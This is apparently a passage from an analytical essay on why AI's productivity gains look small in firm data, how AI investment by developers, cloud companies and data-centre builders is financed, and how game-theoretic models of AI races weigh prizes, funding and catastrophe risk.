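A simple calculation shows how large gains in experiments can become tiny gains in company results. Let $s$ be the share of time that AI saves on a task, $h$ the share of a user's working hours that the task takes up, $u$ the share of staff who use AI for it, and $k$ the share of the saved time that turns into extra output the firm can sell. Then

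$$\text{company-wide gain} \approx s \times h \times u \times k$$

In a hypothetical firm, AI saves 15% of the time on a task that takes up a fifth of the working week. If 30% of staff use it and half the time they save becomes extra output, the firm gains 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.45%, which is close to what executives report. If the firm reorganises so that AI helps with 40% of the work, 80% of staff use it and 90% of the saved time becomes output, the gain rises to about 4.3%, close to the European estimate. The gain is nearly ten times as large, although the AI is equally good in both cases.

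The evidence suggests that $h$ and $u$ were low in most firms. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% didn't use it at all. Of the American firms that hadn't invested in AI by the end of 2025, 42% considered it too immature and 36% said their staff lacked the training.

Several things could make $k$ low too. Some workers who save time may take longer breaks. In 2024, Bick, Blandin and Deming estimated that users were saving 5 to 6% of their working hours, or 1.4% of all working hours in the economy, but noted that some of this might be leisure. Some of the gain is in quality, which raises revenue only if customers pay more or buy more. A bottleneck elsewhere can also stop faster work from raising output. The consultant Brian Elliott told Peck that AI has sped up coding but not deciding what to do with the code. Baslandze and colleagues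 found productivity gains mainly at firms that used AI to develop products or reach customers, and no reliable gain at firms that used it to cut labour costs. The latter firms may have the most reorganising left to do.

The gains are uneven. In the Kenyan trial, the average effect was zero, but some firms gained a lot and others lost a lot. Cron and Sobol had found a similar split among medical wholesalers that bought computers. Furman's guess that a tenth of firms have gained a lot is consistent with Yotzov and colleagues' finding that 11% report some effect, although most of those effects are small. If a few firms account for most of the gain, the typical executive can truthfully report no effect while an AI developer earns well from its heaviest users.

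Another possibility is that AI is less useful to most companies than the experiments suggest, and that reorganising would not help much. The existing studies can't rule this out. The strongest evidence against it is that factories and European firms eventually gained where they invested in more than the AI itself, but in both cases the AI was mostly of an older kind.

### Most of the evidence is about older AI

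By late 2026, AI agents could often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. None of the main studies of firms covers a period when such agents were widely used.

| Study | Period covered | Mostly about | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| McElheran and colleagues | 2012–2021 | Prediction and machine vision in factories | TFP 1–2% lower at first, faster growth later |
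| Aldasoro and colleagues | 2019–2024 | AI before and just after ChatGPT | Labour productivity 4% higher |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | To December 2024 | Chatbots | No effect on pay or hours above 2% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Three years to winter 2025–26 | All AI, most often text generation | Sales per employee 0.29% higher |
| Baslandze and colleagues | 2025 | Mostly subscriptions | Revenue per employee 0.6% higher |

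Even the newest surveys cover a period when most people used AI very little. In Yotzov and colleagues' panel, the share of British executives who didn't use AI at work fell from 45% in early 2025 to 25% by the following winter. A question about the past three years therefore covers a long period of experimenting and a few months of fairly regular use. Imas noted in March 2026 that coding agents such as Claude Code had arrived too recently to affect the figures.

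Measurements of how much AI speeds up a task go out of date quickly because they depend directly on the model, so METR's 19% slowdown is almost no evidence about programming in December 2026. Findings about what happens when firms change their routines should last longer, because they depend more on managers and workers than on the technology. In the calculation above, better models mainly raise $s$ and the number of tasks for which AI is worth using. They do less to raise $k$ while people still need to check and approve the results. An old study is therefore not proof that AI doesn't raise productivity, and a model ten times as capable won't necessarily deliver ten times the gain.

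Baslandze and colleagues' respondents expected AI to raise revenue per employee by 1.8% in 2026, or 1.9% after weighting the sample to resemble the American economy. National labour productivity rose by 2.4% over the year to the third quarter. If AI raised output per employee by as much as the executives expected it to raise revenue, everything else added only about half a point, compared with 1.5 points a year between 2007 and 2019. That is hard to believe, and some of the expected revenue probably comes from higher prices or sales taken from competitors. The American firms in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected a gain of about 2.3% over three years, or roughly 0.8 points a year, which is easier to reconcile with the national figures. The best check on the optimistic forecasts will come from surveying the same executives again. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their surveys twice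 a year from 2026, which will let them track whether the share of firms reporting no effect is falling.

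## Who pays for AI investment while returns lag

AI's users pay for only a small part of what companies are building to serve them. In the third quarter of 2026, the developers OpenAI and Anthropic took in about $27 billion between them. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion that quarter on buildings and equipment, mostly for AI. The rest comes from older businesses such as advertising, and from shareholders and lenders who are betting that users will pay far more later.

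### The route the money takes

Suppose an insurer pays $30 a month for each employee who uses Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic spends much of that on renting computing power, largely from cloud companies, which own very large data centres. The cloud companies add far more of their own money and buy chips, many of them from Nvidia. Nvidia is paid when it delivers the chips, so it profits even if the insurer gains nothing, but the cloud companies need years of rent to recover what they spent.

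AI developers spend some of their investors' money on those same investors' chips and data centres. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia own shares in OpenAI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Signed contracts can therefore overstate demand. Microsoft has contracts for $677 billion of future revenue. In January 2026, when the total was $625 billion, Microsoft said that about 45% came from OpenAI, which can pay only if its sales grow enormously or investors keep funding it.

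### How developers' sales can soar while most users notice little

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Yet about nine in ten executives had told researchers the previous winter that AI had not changed their company's productivity. Both can be true partly because AI spending is still small compared with the economy. At $27 billion a quarter, the two developers' sales are about a third of one per cent of American GDP. Even if American firms paid all of it and exactly recouped it, the average gain would be too small for most executives to notice.

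Heavy users also account for much of the growth. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million over the past year. Its net revenue retention, which compares what existing customers pay now with what they paid a year ago, was about 900%, so a customer that paid $1 million last year would on average now pay about $9 million. Some of these customers are probably among the few firms that have gained a lot, but others may resemble the company with the unexplained $10 million AI bill. Anthropic earns the same revenue from customers that don't benefit until their managers examine the bill.

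Developers' revenue forecasts depend much more on users' returns than their current sales do. OpenAI expects its revenue to rise from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027 (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the median smaller firm planned to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026. At that rate, an extra $70 billion in revenue would require customers with almost 200 million more employees, more than the whole American workforce. OpenAI also sells to consumers and foreign firms, but tripling its revenue would be hard unless many light users became heavy ones, and firms that see no return have little reason to use more AI. A delay in users' returns would therefore first slow developers' growth, perhaps long before many customers cancelled.

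Anthropic's growth has already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this mainly to a few months in which its models compared badly with rivals', so the slowdown doesn't show that users are disappointed with AI in general. Price cuts and discounts also cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters.

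### Cloud companies: profits, then bonds

The four big spenders plan to put $720–740 billion into buildings and equipment in 2026, up from about $250 billion in 2024. Until recently they could pay for this out of their profits, but their free cash flow, the cash a business brings in minus what it spends on buildings and equipment, is falling quickly. 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* ("Five tech giants report results, three with negative free cash flow"), gives third-quarter figures of −$33.5 billion for Amazon, −$9.1 billion for Alphabet, −$2.1 billion for Meta and +$18.6 billion for Microsoft. Together they spent about $26 billion more than they brought in. Over the twelve months to September they still had $62 billion left over, down from $209 billion the year before.

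Companies issue bonds to cover part of the gap between AI investment and returns. The Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud and technology companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all borrowing by companies that rating agencies consider safe. The cloud and technology companies' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. Alphabet has promised to buy $924 billion of equipment, capacity and energy, and has $152 billion of other obligations, mainly leases that haven't started.

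A spending boom reduces profits more slowly than cash flow, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter. About 65% of its infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last seven to forty years. If all of that $51.4 billion went on infrastructure and the buildings lasted twenty years, the quarter's purchases would lower profits by about $6.5 billion a year. A cloud company can therefore report healthy profits for some time after overbuilding. If better chips made the servers obsolete in four years instead of six, the annual cost would rise to about $9.3 billion.

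For now, the cloud companies have plenty of customers. Third-quarter cloud revenue grew from a year earlier by 39% at Amazon, 48% at Microsoft and 103% at Google. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. But S&P Global's credit analysts expect six large companies, including these three, to have negative cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, and to recover only by 2029.

### OpenAI and Anthropic: other people's money

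OpenAI and Anthropic have no advertising or retail empire to fall back on, and their finances have moved far apart.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | about $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Future computing costs | $856 billion planned | $895 billion in signed commitments, nearly all for computing |
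| Latest fundraising | about $11 billion of $20 billion sought | at least $81 billion from its share listing |
| Valuation | $1.25 trillion sought | $1.4 trillion in early December |

OpenAI had $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and lost $21 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than previously forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In February it told investors that its computing would cost about $600 billion, but by July that figure had risen to $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

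OpenAI's investors are becoming harder to persuade. In September the company set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and it has since cut both figures. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that about $11 billion has come in and that one financial adviser had found no wealthy client interested. At the current rate of spending, $11 billion would last about three months. OpenAI has postponed its share listing to 2027, and it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive.

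Anthropic is in a much stronger position. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but lost $567 million in the third, mainly because it rented $5 billion of computing at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long contracts. A further $2 billion of costs came from matching its employees' donations and used no cash. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including an unused credit line. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in hand in its October prospectus. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Dina, citing the Financial Times, puts the sum above $100 billion.

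But Anthropic has also promised to spend far more money than it has. Mowshowitz estimated its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion in October, and an amended filing a week later put the total at $895.4 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that this total excludes another $150–175 billion of estimated payments. Spread evenly over two decades, $895 billion would be about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic could manage that if its sales kept growing, but if they stayed flat, it would have trouble paying its staff and training new models.

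Some of Anthropic's new shareholders have already lost money. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares sold for $83 and opened at $111.50 on 19 November. By early December the company's value had fallen from more than $2 trillion at the opening to $1.4 trillion, so anyone who bought at the opening price had lost about 30% in two weeks. Anthropic's customers and sales hardly changed over those two weeks.

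### Data centre builders: borrowed money and few tenants

Some data centres belong to specialist builders that borrow heavily and rent out their chips to a few large customers. CoreWeave, the best known, earned 62% of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft, according to its prospectus.

Suppose a builder finances a data centre with $2 billion of its own money and $8 billion borrowed at 9% interest, to be repaid over five years. It owes the lenders about $2.06 billion a year. If rent brings in $2.4 billion a year after electricity and staff, the owners keep about $340 million. If that income falls by 20%, to $1.92 billion, the builder can't cover its payments, and the lenders may end up owning the data centre. A cloud company that had paid for the same data centre from its profits would earn a poor return but have no lenders to repay.

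Loans like these can still leave cloud companies with some of the risk. Meta has agreed to provide 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, while others put up about $33 billion. It has also agreed to lease the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. Many such projects borrow through separate companies that cloud companies support with leases or guarantees, and the Bank of England warns that this makes the eventual liabilities hard to assess.

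If AI's users keep waiting for returns, OpenAI would probably suffer first, because it needs new money most urgently and at a valuation that assumes very fast growth. A developer that can't raise money would try to delay or renegotiate its computing contracts, which would hurt the builders that had borrowed against them, and then their lenders. There may already be signs of weakness. In early December The Information reported unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia chips, only a few months after Anthropic had paid a premium for computing at short notice. The cloud companies would suffer later and could withstand more, though Alphabet could not easily back out of $924 billion of purchases.

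### What happened when investors had doubts

Investors have seriously questioned the returns on AI at least four times since 2024. Each time, share prices fell but the biggest spenders kept spending.

| When | What prompted the doubts | Share prices | What the big spenders did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2024 | Analysts at Goldman Sachs and the venture firm Sequoia asked where the revenue would come from | The Nasdaq index fell more than 10% from its July peak | Spent over $400 billion in 2025, up from $250 billion in 2024 |
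| January 2025 | The Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to leading models at low cost | Nvidia lost 17%, or about $590 billion, in a day | Within two weeks Alphabet planned $75 billion for 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion |
| August 2025 | An MIT project reported that 95% of organisations had no return from generative AI | The Nasdaq fell about 1.5% on its worst day that week | By October Alphabet had raised its 2025 plan from $85 billion to $91–93 billion |
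| October–November 2026 | Heavy spending, weak cash flow and worries about financing | Chip shares lost a quarter of their value | Kept their combined 2026 plans almost unchanged and promised more for 2027 |

Only the August 2025 episode was mainly about the returns of firms that use AI, and it was the mildest. The MIT figure rested on thin evidence from a few hundred interviews, survey answers and public announcements. A weak American jobs report and a rise in Japanese interest rates made the 2024 fall much worse. DeepSeek raised the worry that developers might need fewer chips than investors had assumed.

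The largest fall came in autumn 2026. On 29 October Alphabet's shares fell almost 13%, the worst day in its history, although Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that investors were worried about Alphabet's search business, where growth had slowed from 17% to 12% in a quarter. Search pays for much of Alphabet's building, so weaker search makes the AI spending riskier even when the AI itself sells well. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5% (*AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, The Next Web, November 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, November 2026) attributed that day's losses to fears about financing, returns on AI spending and political resistance to data centres. Later in the month Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion of value in a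 single week, though prices partly recovered.

The four companies' combined spending plan for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–745 billion in July, then hardly changed, standing at $720–740 billion by the end of October. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Amazon and Alphabet said they would spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four could reach $1 trillion. However, the companies announced these plans before the worst of the November falls in share prices. Their next plans, due in early 2027, will be a better test of whether lower share prices lead them to change their spending.

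Executives defend the spending by arguing that building too little is riskier than building too much. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than that of overinvesting, partly because Google could use spare data centres for its other products. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate but that moving too slowly was riskier. Amazon's Andy Jassy told investors in October 2026 that it would be more convenient to spread the cost over 25 years, but that customers wanted the capacity now.

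The argument is reasonable for a company that can absorb the loss if it is wrong. If Google builds two years too early, it loses some money and fills the buildings later, but a builder that borrowed 80% of the cost may not survive that long. Executives also have a personal reason to favor building, since a chief executive who builds too much usually keeps the job, while one who misses the next big technology may not. Pichai's point about spare capacity weakens as spending grows, because no other Google product could use hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of AI chips.

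Falling confidence has so far affected the companies that need outside money much more than those that spend their own. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that some investors reduced their allocations at the end of October, in the same week that AI shares fell. Even OpenAI hasn't announced smaller plans, but carrying out its existing ones now depends on investors who have shown they are less willing to pay.

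### Railways and fibre-optic cables

Two earlier groups of investors paid for large networks well before enough customers arrived. In Britain, railway share prices roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their peak value by 1850. Buyers typically paid a small deposit and owed the rest whenever the company called for it, so construction spending kept growing after share prices began to fall. It reached about 7% of national income in 1847. By comparison, the four technology companies plan to spend a little over 2% of American GDP in 2026, part of it abroad. Andrew Odlyzko, a historian of technology manias, argued in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010) that investors could have worked out from existing traffic figures that there would be too few passengers to justify the share prices.

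Railway shareholders lost heavily, including many middle-class families who had to pay for lines they no longer wanted. Parliament had approved thousands of miles that no one built. But the network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to more than 6,000 in 1850, and trains ran on most of it for over a century.

In the late 1990s American telecoms companies laid tens of millions of miles of optical fibre, encouraged by claims that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratory, had found that it was doubling about once a year. The companies raised the money by selling bonds, and equipment makers lent them more to buy equipment. Lucent alone promised about $8 billion of such loans. When lenders stopped buying the bonds, spending roughly halved within three years. It fell much faster than railway building had, because nobody was obliged to keep paying.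 WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, and investors in Singapore later bought most of Global Crossing for $250 million, a tiny fraction of what its network had cost. Lenders and suppliers lost money along with the shareholders. Customers got very cheap bandwidth, which later helped make online video and cloud computing affordable.

AI in 2026 has features of both. Long purchase commitments resemble the railway shareholders' calls, and could keep construction going well after investors lose interest. OpenAI and the debt-funded builders are closer to the telecoms companies, since they need new funding every year. But today's data centres are mostly busy, whereas in 2002 companies were using only a few per cent of the fibre in the ground.

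An AI bust would also leave less behind than the railway and fibre busts did. Railway embankments and buried fibre lasted for decades while demand caught up. The buildings and power connections of AI data centres may last as long, but about two-thirds of Alphabet's infrastructure spending goes on equipment with a life of about six years. If users get their full returns around 2030, as the experience with computers suggests, servers installed in 2024 will be worn out or obsolete by then, and someone will have to buy replacements before the gains have covered the cost of the original servers.

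## When weak returns speed up a race and when they slow it

Servers that wear out before the gains arrive look like a bad purchase. A developer may still buy them if it believes a rival with more servers would take most of the market. How much it should spend depends on what winning is worth, what its rivals spend and how much money it can raise. Weak returns can change all three, in ways that may raise or lower spending.

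### A contest for one prize

Economists often model this kind of spending as a contest. Suppose that $N$ developers compete for a prize worth $V$, and that each developer's chance of winning equals its share of everyone's spending. A developer that spends $x$ while its rivals together spend $Y$ can expect to make

$$\frac{x}{x+Y}\,V - x$$

It should add money until the last dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly one dollar, which happens when $VY/(x+Y)^2 = 1$. If the developers are identical, $Y$ equals $(N-1)x$, and each one spends

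$$x = \frac{V(N-1)}{N^2}$$

Suppose three developers compete for a $900 billion prize. Each spends $200 billion for a one-in-three chance of winning, so each expects to make $100 billion. If all three spent $20 billion instead, their chances would be the same and together they would keep nearly all of the prize. But if only one developer cut its spending to $20 billion, it would have only a 5% chance of winning and would expect to make $23 billion.

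Revenue from today's models does not appear in the formula. If each developer also earned $50 billion from its current customers, it would get that money whether it spent $200 billion or $201 billion on the race, so the best amount to spend would stay the same. Poor sales would change that amount only if they changed the prize, the number of rivals or what each developer can afford.

Slow adoption could delay the prize. If it comes five years later and developers discount at 10% a year, the prize is worth $559 billion today, and each developer spends $124 billion. Poor sales could also drive one developer out, and each of the two survivors would then spend $225 billion. If cash runs short and one developer can raise only $100 billion, each of the others spends about $217 billion.

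| What weak returns do | Spending by each developer ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 600 |
| Push the prize back five years | 124 | 373 |
| Drive one developer out | 225 | 450 |
| Limit one developer to 100 | 217, 217 and 100 | 534 |
| Limit all three to 100 | 100 | 300 |

Total industry spending falls in all of these cases, but the better-funded survivors race harder in two of them, so anyone watching only the survivors would conclude that the slump had intensified competition. If the shortage hits all three developers, each one's expected profit doubles to $200 billion, because the shortage forces them all to spend less, which none would choose to do alone.

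A developer does not automatically cut its spending when its rivals cut theirs, either. If the other two cut their combined spending from $400 billion to $300 billion, its best reply is to raise its own to about $220 billion, because each dollar now buys a larger share. It would go below $200 billion only if they cut their total to less than $100 billion. This fits what some company leaders have said. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recall that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but doubted that anyone could enforce a pause.

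### What the formula leaves out

The contest assumes that a dollar of research costs a dollar. But a developer with long contracts for computing has to pay for the chips however it uses them, so the cost of using them for research is the sales it could have made by serving customers instead. If each chip earns a fifth less from customers, research becomes a fifth cheaper, and the formula gives a quarter more of it, the equivalent of $250 billion per developer, up from $200 billion.

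Weak returns can therefore speed up the whole race, but only if the developers already have the chips and the prize keeps its value. If the disappointing sales also cut the prize by a fifth, the two effects would cancel exactly.

Low profits can also speed up a race, because a company that earns little from its product has less to lose by replacing it. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains the basic incentive. If a company's old product earns $40 million a year and a new one would earn $100 million, the company gains $60 million a year by inventing it, while a newcomer gains the full $100 million. *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (Reinganum, 1983) extends this to races in which nobody knows when the invention will come. The established company keeps earning from its old product until someone succeeds, so it has less reason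 to hurry than a newcomer. It would hurry more if that product earned only $10 million a year.

This effect weakens when a rival is about to release the new product anyway. The company will lose the $40 million whether it wins or not, so it is choosing between $100 million and nothing. AI developers are often in this position, since a few months with inferior models were enough to slow Anthropic's growth. The replacement effect probably matters more for Alphabet, whose search business AI could replace. As growth in search slows, Alphabet has less to protect by holding back, although it also has less money to spend.

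Uncertainty usually favours waiting. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and will be worth $180 million if demand is strong or $40 million if it is weak, with even odds. Building now has an expected profit of $10 million. Waiting a year to find out, and building only if demand is strong, is worth about $36 million today. Even if a rival might take the whole market during that year, waiting is still better unless the chance of that exceeds about 73%.

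Disappointing returns raise that threshold. If the odds of strong demand fall to 45%, building now is worth only $3 million and waiting is worth $33 million, so building makes sense only if the perceived chance of being beaten reaches 91%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) cites work by Weeds in which rivals facing enough uncertainty both hold back, each waiting for the other to move. Weak returns by themselves make waiting more attractive, but fear of arriving second can remove the value of waiting.

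Owners of a company near failure have the opposite incentive. Suppose a company owes $100 million and has assets worth $90 million. If it takes no risks, the lenders get everything. If it instead puts everything into a project with a one-in-five chance of returning $200 million and a four-in-five chance of returning $25 million, its assets are worth $60 million on average, a loss of $30 million. But the owners now have a one-in-five chance of keeping $100 million, so on average they gain $20 million and the lenders lose $50 million. Michael Jensen and William Meckling described this incentive in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). Computing contracts work much like debt here, because a developer that fails leaves the data centre's owner with part of the loss. A developer near failure might therefore put its last money into one enormous training run.

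Companies in financial trouble don't always take bigger risks. Lenders often set conditions to prevent it, and managers who want to keep their jobs may become cautious. In *Risk Shifting versus Risk Management* (2009), Joshua Rauh found that American companies with weak credit ratings and poorly funded pension plans invested their pension money more safely than others did. An AI start-up whose shareholders invested in the hope of enormous returns may behave differently, but nobody has tested this on AI developers.

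### Races that everyone can lose

Models of AI races usually include a danger that 1980s models of patent races lacked, that the winner's haste causes a disaster for everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI, each of which can gain speed by skimping on safety. The danger can rise with the number of teams and the hostility between them, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Information about rivals also increases the danger. A slump that removed one team could therefore make the race safer, though it might not if the remaining teams were evenly matched and hostile.

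Tan's model is bleaker, because in it a larger disaster does nothing to deter the racers. Suppose that rushing out an AI has a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each of two companies $500 billion, and that otherwise the first company wins $100 billion. Going first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500, an expected loss of $20 billion. Letting the rival go first means an expected loss of $100 billion, because the company faces the same risk of disaster with no chance of the prize. Going first is therefore better by $80 billion. If the disaster cost $5 trillion, both options would be far worse, but the difference would still be $80 billion. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the cases in which companies go ahead at an expected loss.

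A smaller prize can keep these companies from racing, even though a larger disaster can't. If going first costs $60 billion, a prize of $100 billion is enough to make them race. If weak returns halve the prize, going first gains only $40 billion and they stay out. The example also depends on the rival going ahead whatever the company does. If holding back led the rival to hold back too, each company would get zero, which is better than losing $20 billion. Tan mentions a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) in which companies show restraint when the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. That model covers the choice before a race begins, whereas Tan assumes one is under way.

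*Racing to Ruin* models two companies that watch each other and keep developing until each decides to stop for good. Every advance raises the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. A company continues as long as the next step raises its profit, in percentage terms, by more than it adds to that risk. The level of profit therefore doesn't affect the decision. A company that earns $1 billion and one that earns $10 billion would stop at the same point if each step raised their profits by the same proportion.

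In one of the examples that Fudenberg and Koh work through, customers divide themselves between the two companies according to whose technology is better. The furthest that the companies will go is

$$\tau^R = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{\beta+\gamma/2}{\lambda_0}$$

where $\beta$ is how fast better technology enlarges the revenue at stake, $\gamma$ is how readily customers move to the leader, $\lambda_0$ is the danger at the start and $\kappa$ is how fast it grows. With values that they use in their charts ($\beta=0.3$, $\gamma=1$, $\lambda_0=0.2$ and $\kappa=0.4$), the limit is about 3.5 units of progress. If better technology did not enlarge revenue at all, so that $\beta$ was zero, the limit would fall only to 2.3. Competition for the same customers would carry the companies two-thirds of the way.

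In another example, weak returns make companies go further. Better technology cuts production costs, and each company chooses how much to sell. Costs start at 1 and the danger stays constant. If the highest price any customer would pay falls from 5 to 4, the limit rises from 0.59 to 0.81. A company with thin margins gains proportionately more from each cut in costs, so it accepts more danger. This is the closest these models come to supporting the claim that weak returns intensify racing. But development costs nothing in the model, so neither company can run out of money.

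In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the companies can slow down or pause and later resume. Disaster can strike only when the more advanced company is ahead of what safety research can handle. Let $g$ be the speed of safety research as a fraction of full development speed, $\alpha$ the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and $\beta$ the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. If the danger is below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$, the companies cannot sustain restraint. If it is above $(1-g)\alpha$, an all-out race is no longer an equilibrium. Between these levels, either restraint or an all-out race is possible, depending on how each company expects the other to respond.

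For example, suppose safety research moves half as fast as development, a company's own progress raises its profit by 20% a year, and its rival's progress lowers it by 10%. The two thresholds are then 5% and 10% a year. With a danger of 9% a year, the companies might race or pace themselves. If returns weaken so that a company's own progress raises its profit by only 16%, the thresholds fall to 3% and 8%, which rules out the all-out race.

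Impatience can slow a race or speed it up. In the simple contest, a higher discount rate slowed the race by reducing the present value of a distant prize. But when danger grows as the companies pull further ahead of safety, a company that discounts the future heavily is more willing to race, because the extra profit comes early and the worst danger late. A developer that needs impressive results before its next fundraising is impatient in this sense. A nervous capital market can therefore have either effect, depending on whether the money from racing arrives before the danger or after it. Secrecy also favours racing, since a company that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

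None of these companies ever has to raise money for research. Money is central to the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), where AGI means AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. In the model, more money for each company always brings AGI sooner, so a financing squeeze slows the race. The effect on danger depends on the number of companies. When there are few, winning is worth more than nothing even after allowing for disaster, and extra money makes them safer. Beyond a critical number, companies keep racing even though they expect winning to be worth less than nothing, and extra money makes them more dangerous. In an account of the research from the authors' university (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that companies suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they take part, so they "may as well participate". A funding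 slump could therefore slow the race in either case, making a crowded race safer but a race between two or three companies more dangerous.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan estimates how much time a race takes away. In the model, three labs start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human experts in every field. One lab wins a prize of half of what the industry is worth at the end, and all three share the other half equally. A year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5, but arriving first doesn't guarantee the prize. A disaster at any lab destroys everything for all of them.

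When the labs race, they put half of their chips into research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A shared rule that maximised their joint profit would cut research to 0.06% of chips, almost stopping it, and delay the finish to 69 months, with a 6% probability of catastrophe. A milder rule that allowed at most 12 months of delay would have them finish in 30 months, with a 47% probability of catastrophe.

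The reason for the gap is the price that each lab puts on a month's delay. Under the common rule, a month is worth giving up if it lowers the total hazard (the monthly risks added up) by 0.0025, because all the labs lose together is a month's discounting. A lab on its own requires a reduction of 0.083, which is 33 times as much. It counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates, and each month's head start takes some of the prize from its rivals. Formally, a racing lab delays only if the reduction is at least

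$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of labs, $r$ the monthly discount rate, $\pi$ the prize's share of the industry's final value, and $\kappa$ how much a month's head start counts. With Gan's values the two terms are 0.0075 and 0.075, so the contest for the prize accounts for most of the hurdle.

The contest's share of the extra danger depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule disappears. If Gan first makes each lab count all the danger it causes, the contest explains only 39% of the gap. The average of the two orders is 65%. When the danger of an all-out race is 25% instead of 75%, these figures fall to 69%, 20% and 44%. The contest and the labs' failure to count all the danger they cause strengthen each other, and neither alone produces a race this fast.

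Weak returns slow this race if they shrink the prize. If the prize is a quarter of the industry's value instead of half, the labs cut research from 50% to 8% of their chips and take about 29 months. Losing a rival also slows them: with two labs instead of three, each puts 11% of its chips into research and they take about 28 months. In the simple contest, the survivors spent more after losing a rival. Gan's two labs do less research because each counts half of the danger it creates, not a third, and has only one rival to take the prize from.

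The labs' payoff in Gan's model leaves out sales to customers, so a lab loses nothing by moving customers' chips to research. The model therefore can't measure how much poor sales would speed up the race by reducing the revenue a lab gives up when it moves those chips. Gan also fixes safety at 5%, because labs that could choose their own safety spending would move all of the customers' chips into safety.

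Gan's numbers also depend heavily on assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and only the 69 months is a result. If the danger at full speed were 25%, Gan's formula for arrival dates would give about 48 months under the common rule. If the race took 36 months, the formula would give 84 months under that rule.

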